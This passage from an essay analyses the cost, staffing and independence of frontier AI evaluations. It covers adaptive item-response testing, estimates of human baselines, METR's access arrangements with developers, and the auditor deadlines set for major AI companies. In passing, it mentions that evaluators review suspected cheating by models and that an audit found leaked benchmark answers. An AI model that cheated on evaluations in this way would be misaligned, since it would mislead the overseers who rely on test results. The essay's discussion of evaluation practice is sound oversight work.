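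The wait for baselines is even harder to avoid. A 160-hour baseline takes four working weeks, about a tenth of the test's maximum life. A year later, a 1,600-hour baseline would take 40 weeks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the length of the new tasks in about the same time, so the test would reach the end of its useful life just as the baselines were finished. An evaluator can hire more people to time more tasks at once, but each task still takes as long. Splitting a task among several people would shorten it, but the baseline would then measure a team's speed instead of one person's.

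Testing a finished model takes time too. METR estimates that its roughly 1,000 runs per model should in theory take a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks. This is because staff have to get the model working with a suitable harness, restart runs when the software breaks, repair tasks, and have several people review suspected cheating. More computing power shortens only part of this work. An outside tester who gets access a week before a release may have to choose between skipping some checks and reporting after the model is public. Longer tasks make this worse, since a single TasteVal run can last five days, leaving that tester almost no time for a second attempt.

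Staff shortages also limit which models get tested. METR was hiring heavily in the winter of 2025–26, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Later in 2026, its list of results still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR prioritises evaluations that inform risk assessments, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

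## Ways to lower the cost, and who pays

Evaluators can save money by giving each model fewer tasks, by estimating how long people need instead of timing them, or by having models do work that experts now do. The earlier example, a test with 160-hour tasks, costs about $2.1 million a year. Building the tasks accounts for two-thirds of that and running the models for about a quarter, so saving on runs helps much less than saving on human baselines.

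### Choosing questions for each model

In adaptive testing, a program picks each question according to the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted the method from educational exams. Their version of item response theory gives each question a discrimination a as well as a difficulty b. A model of ability θ answers correctly with probability

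P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

so a high a means that the chance of a correct answer rises steeply around b. The information that the question yields about the model's ability is

I = a² P(1 − P).

The test then runs as follows:

1. Before testing, the evaluator estimates a and b for every question from earlier models' results.
2. The program calculates I for each unused question at the current estimate of θ, and asks the question with the highest value.
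3. It updates θ using all the answers so far. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question.
4. It stops after a set number of questions, or once the standard error of θ is small enough.

Suppose the current estimate is θ = 1. A question with b = 1 and a = 1 gives 0.25. A question with b = 2 and a = 2 gives 0.42, so the program selects it, even though the model has only a 12% chance of answering it correctly.

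Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from 102 models' results on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many points during training. To check validity, they used each score to predict the model's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. They also measured how much the score jumped up and down between one point in training and the next, relative to the overall improvement. Lower is better for both measures:

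| Questions per benchmark | Rank error, random questions | Rank error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random questions | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptive questions did nearly as well as 500 random ones on both measures. The gain in validity came mostly from the scoring. With 500 random questions, estimating θ instead of counting correct answers cut the rank error to 8.4. Adaptive selection lowered it by only another 0.1 but more than halved the fluctuation.

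The method also avoids most questions with wrong answer keys. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions are mislabelled. The program rarely picks those because it selects questions for their Fisher information, which depends on the square of their discrimination.

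These results come from models still in training, most of them with about seven billion parameters. The method is weakest for frontier models, because it can't estimate the difficulty of questions that no earlier model has solved and gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A new model that is stronger than its predecessors will quickly reach these questions. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly, but this requires running new models on many questions, which is expensive for agents.

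Adaptive selection also needs a large pool of questions. With only 20 long tasks, giving each model the best ten would save up to $350,000 a year in runs and checking, but would make each result much less precise. The most informative questions would also go to many models, so they might leak sooner.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same selection rule to safety benchmarks. The rule suits comparisons of how models usually behave, but it would be a poor way to search for rare failures. A question that a model passes 99.9% of the time gives almost no information about the model's average ability, but it may expose the failure the evaluator is looking for.

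A simpler way to cut costs is to run only the hardest tasks. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 just 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not set a bound and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

### Estimating how long people take

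Timing people accounts for almost nine-tenths of the cost of building the first set of 160-hour tasks. Asking experts to estimate how long each task would take costs far less, and METR already relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. Experts' estimates in *APEX-Agents* were about a quarter too high on average, which is encouraging, but those tasks took less than two hours each.

When horizons double every 3.6 months, estimates that are all 25% too high make models look about one month ahead of where they are. An error of a factor of 2.3, the typical difference between two people in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, corresponds to more than four months of progress.

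A compromise is to time a few randomly chosen tasks and use them to correct the other estimates. Suppose the ratio of actual to estimated time typically varies by a factor of 2.3 from task to task. Timing five of the 20 tasks once each would cost $80,000 and leave the average off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.2 for timing all 20 once. The five attempts would still take four weeks, and some might fail. Using estimates alone avoids this wait, an advantage that grows as tasks get longer.

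Evaluators could also estimate task difficulty from models' results. Fithian re-estimated time horizons this way, using item response theory, and the new estimates better predicted results held back from the analysis. A scale based only on models' results would need no human timings, but readers could no longer compare a model's ability with a day or a week of human work, which is the main attraction of a time horizon. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as tests come to include longer tasks.

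### Having models do the work

Models can already repair scorers and search for failures, but each saving has a drawback. The hacker-fixer loop described earlier reuses repairs to shared scoring code across many tasks, so a bad repair, like the one on KernelBench, can affect many tasks too.

A weak attacker's failure to break a scenario proves little, so an evaluator might run a cheap attacker first and pay for a stronger one only in the scenarios the cheap one fails to break. This would have saved almost nothing in Google's experiment with teams of attacking models, because the weaker Gemini models broke almost none of the 100 scenarios.

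Designing a new evaluation is harder to automate. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and METR rated their work "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". A design could be above the bar and still not be useful if the bar is only a minimum standard.

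The test relied on the judgment of METR's own staff, who know what their organisation needs, so another evaluator might have found some of the designs useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks like this, where success is hard to verify.

Models and simpler programs can renew a test within a design that people have chosen, as Bloom and ArxivRoll do. For now, people have to decide what is worth measuring and what would count as evidence of it. That may change soon, given how much the ratings improved in a year.

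Even a model that wrote good tasks for nothing would save little on a test of long tasks, because writing them is a small part of the cost. The table applies each saving to the example separately, ignoring the small cost of experts' estimates:

| Change | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| None | $2.1 million |
| Models write all the tasks at no cost | $1.9 million |
| Each model attempts half the tasks, chosen adaptively | $1.8 million |
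| People attempt five tasks once each, and experts estimate the rest | $1.0 million |
| Experts estimate every time | $0.9 million |

Only the last two changes cut the cost by more than half, and both make the time horizon less certain. The changes could rank very differently for a test of short questions with no human baselines, because most of the cost would come from writing the questions and running the test.

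### Who pays for evaluations

Developers have the best access to their models and a direct interest in the results. Their work can still be reliable. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, exposed leaked answers in its own models. But a developer decides which of its internal tests to publish, and can stop maintaining one that has become inconvenient.

Prize sponsors pay for new questions or attacks, but usually not for maintenance. Other teams later found many of the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, for example. Companies that sell evaluations or related services have a steadier income, but that income can create conflicts of interest like Scale AI's. A customer that pays to test its own product also has little reason to fund a shared benchmark that competitors can use.

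METR is a nonprofit supported by charitable funding. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) puts its staff at about 35 and reports that its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. These resources are modest compared with what the 160-hour example requires. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the first set of baselines takes about five person-years. The set needed a year later would take 53 person-years, more than METR's entire staff could provide in a year, and its $9.7 million cost would use up nearly all of the RAND money.

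METR also has much other work. Between June and November 2026 it published evaluations of at least four models, an assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic and its update on time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues list eleven contributors to the November update alone, so SE Gyges seems too pessimistic in doubting that more than a tiny fraction of the staff work directly on evaluations.

Governments can pay for tests that nobody would buy, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges and alignment tests, and they don't depend on developers for income. But public funding brings political pressure. The US centre formerly called CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White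 House office, which has raised concerns about its independence.

### Independence without payment

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does accept free use of their models. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided access and tokens. SE Gyges objects that the tokens METR receives are worth money, perhaps millions of dollars. Gyges also traces the RAND money to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, but concedes having no proof that anyone meant the money to reach METR.

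METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

METR's dependence on developers for access is a greater problem than the cost of tokens. With enough money, METR could buy tokens for any released model, but it can't test an unreleased one without the developer's consent, and the developer sets the terms. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access under an unpaid agreement and used five tasks. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

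Limited access also makes an evaluator rely on what the developer provides. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 that same month, its main evidence included Anthropic's figures for 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own. This is much cheaper than testing everything independently, but it means that most of the measurements come from the developer.

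Broader access has come with limits on publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and private information about how they used and monitored AI. In return, each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so a company unhappy with one round could decline to join the next.

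The terms were clearer in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and state whether a finding depended on them. So readers can see where evidence is missing, which they usually can't when a developer edits a summary. But they still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

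SE Gyges argues that only a legal requirement would solve this, because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. That is a strong argument against treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker one against METR's measurements, which can be accurate even if the developer could have refused them. The main risk is that an evaluator avoids findings that might lead a developer to deny it future access, and outsiders would have difficulty detecting that.

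### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same, Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. These are the first deadlines under an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September, and the companies and the administration's AI task force set them on 3 December.

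A roadmap of technical safety controls for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity is due by the same date, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is not binding, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

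In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's criteria for independence are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially.

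Those criteria are hard to meet when companies hire their own auditors. An auditor with many clients can risk losing one, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a firm that specialises in testing them will depend heavily on each. An unpaid evaluator avoids this problem but has to find money elsewhere. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to "partner with" independent auditors or evaluators, which could include unpaid ones.

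None of the reported commitments sets aside money for new tests or requires auditors to replace old ones. An auditor could apparently meet the deadline by reviewing documents or running a saturated benchmark. If the six companies shared the cost of the 160-hour test, each would pay about $350,000 in the first year. They would also need someone outside the companies to choose the tasks and keep them secret.
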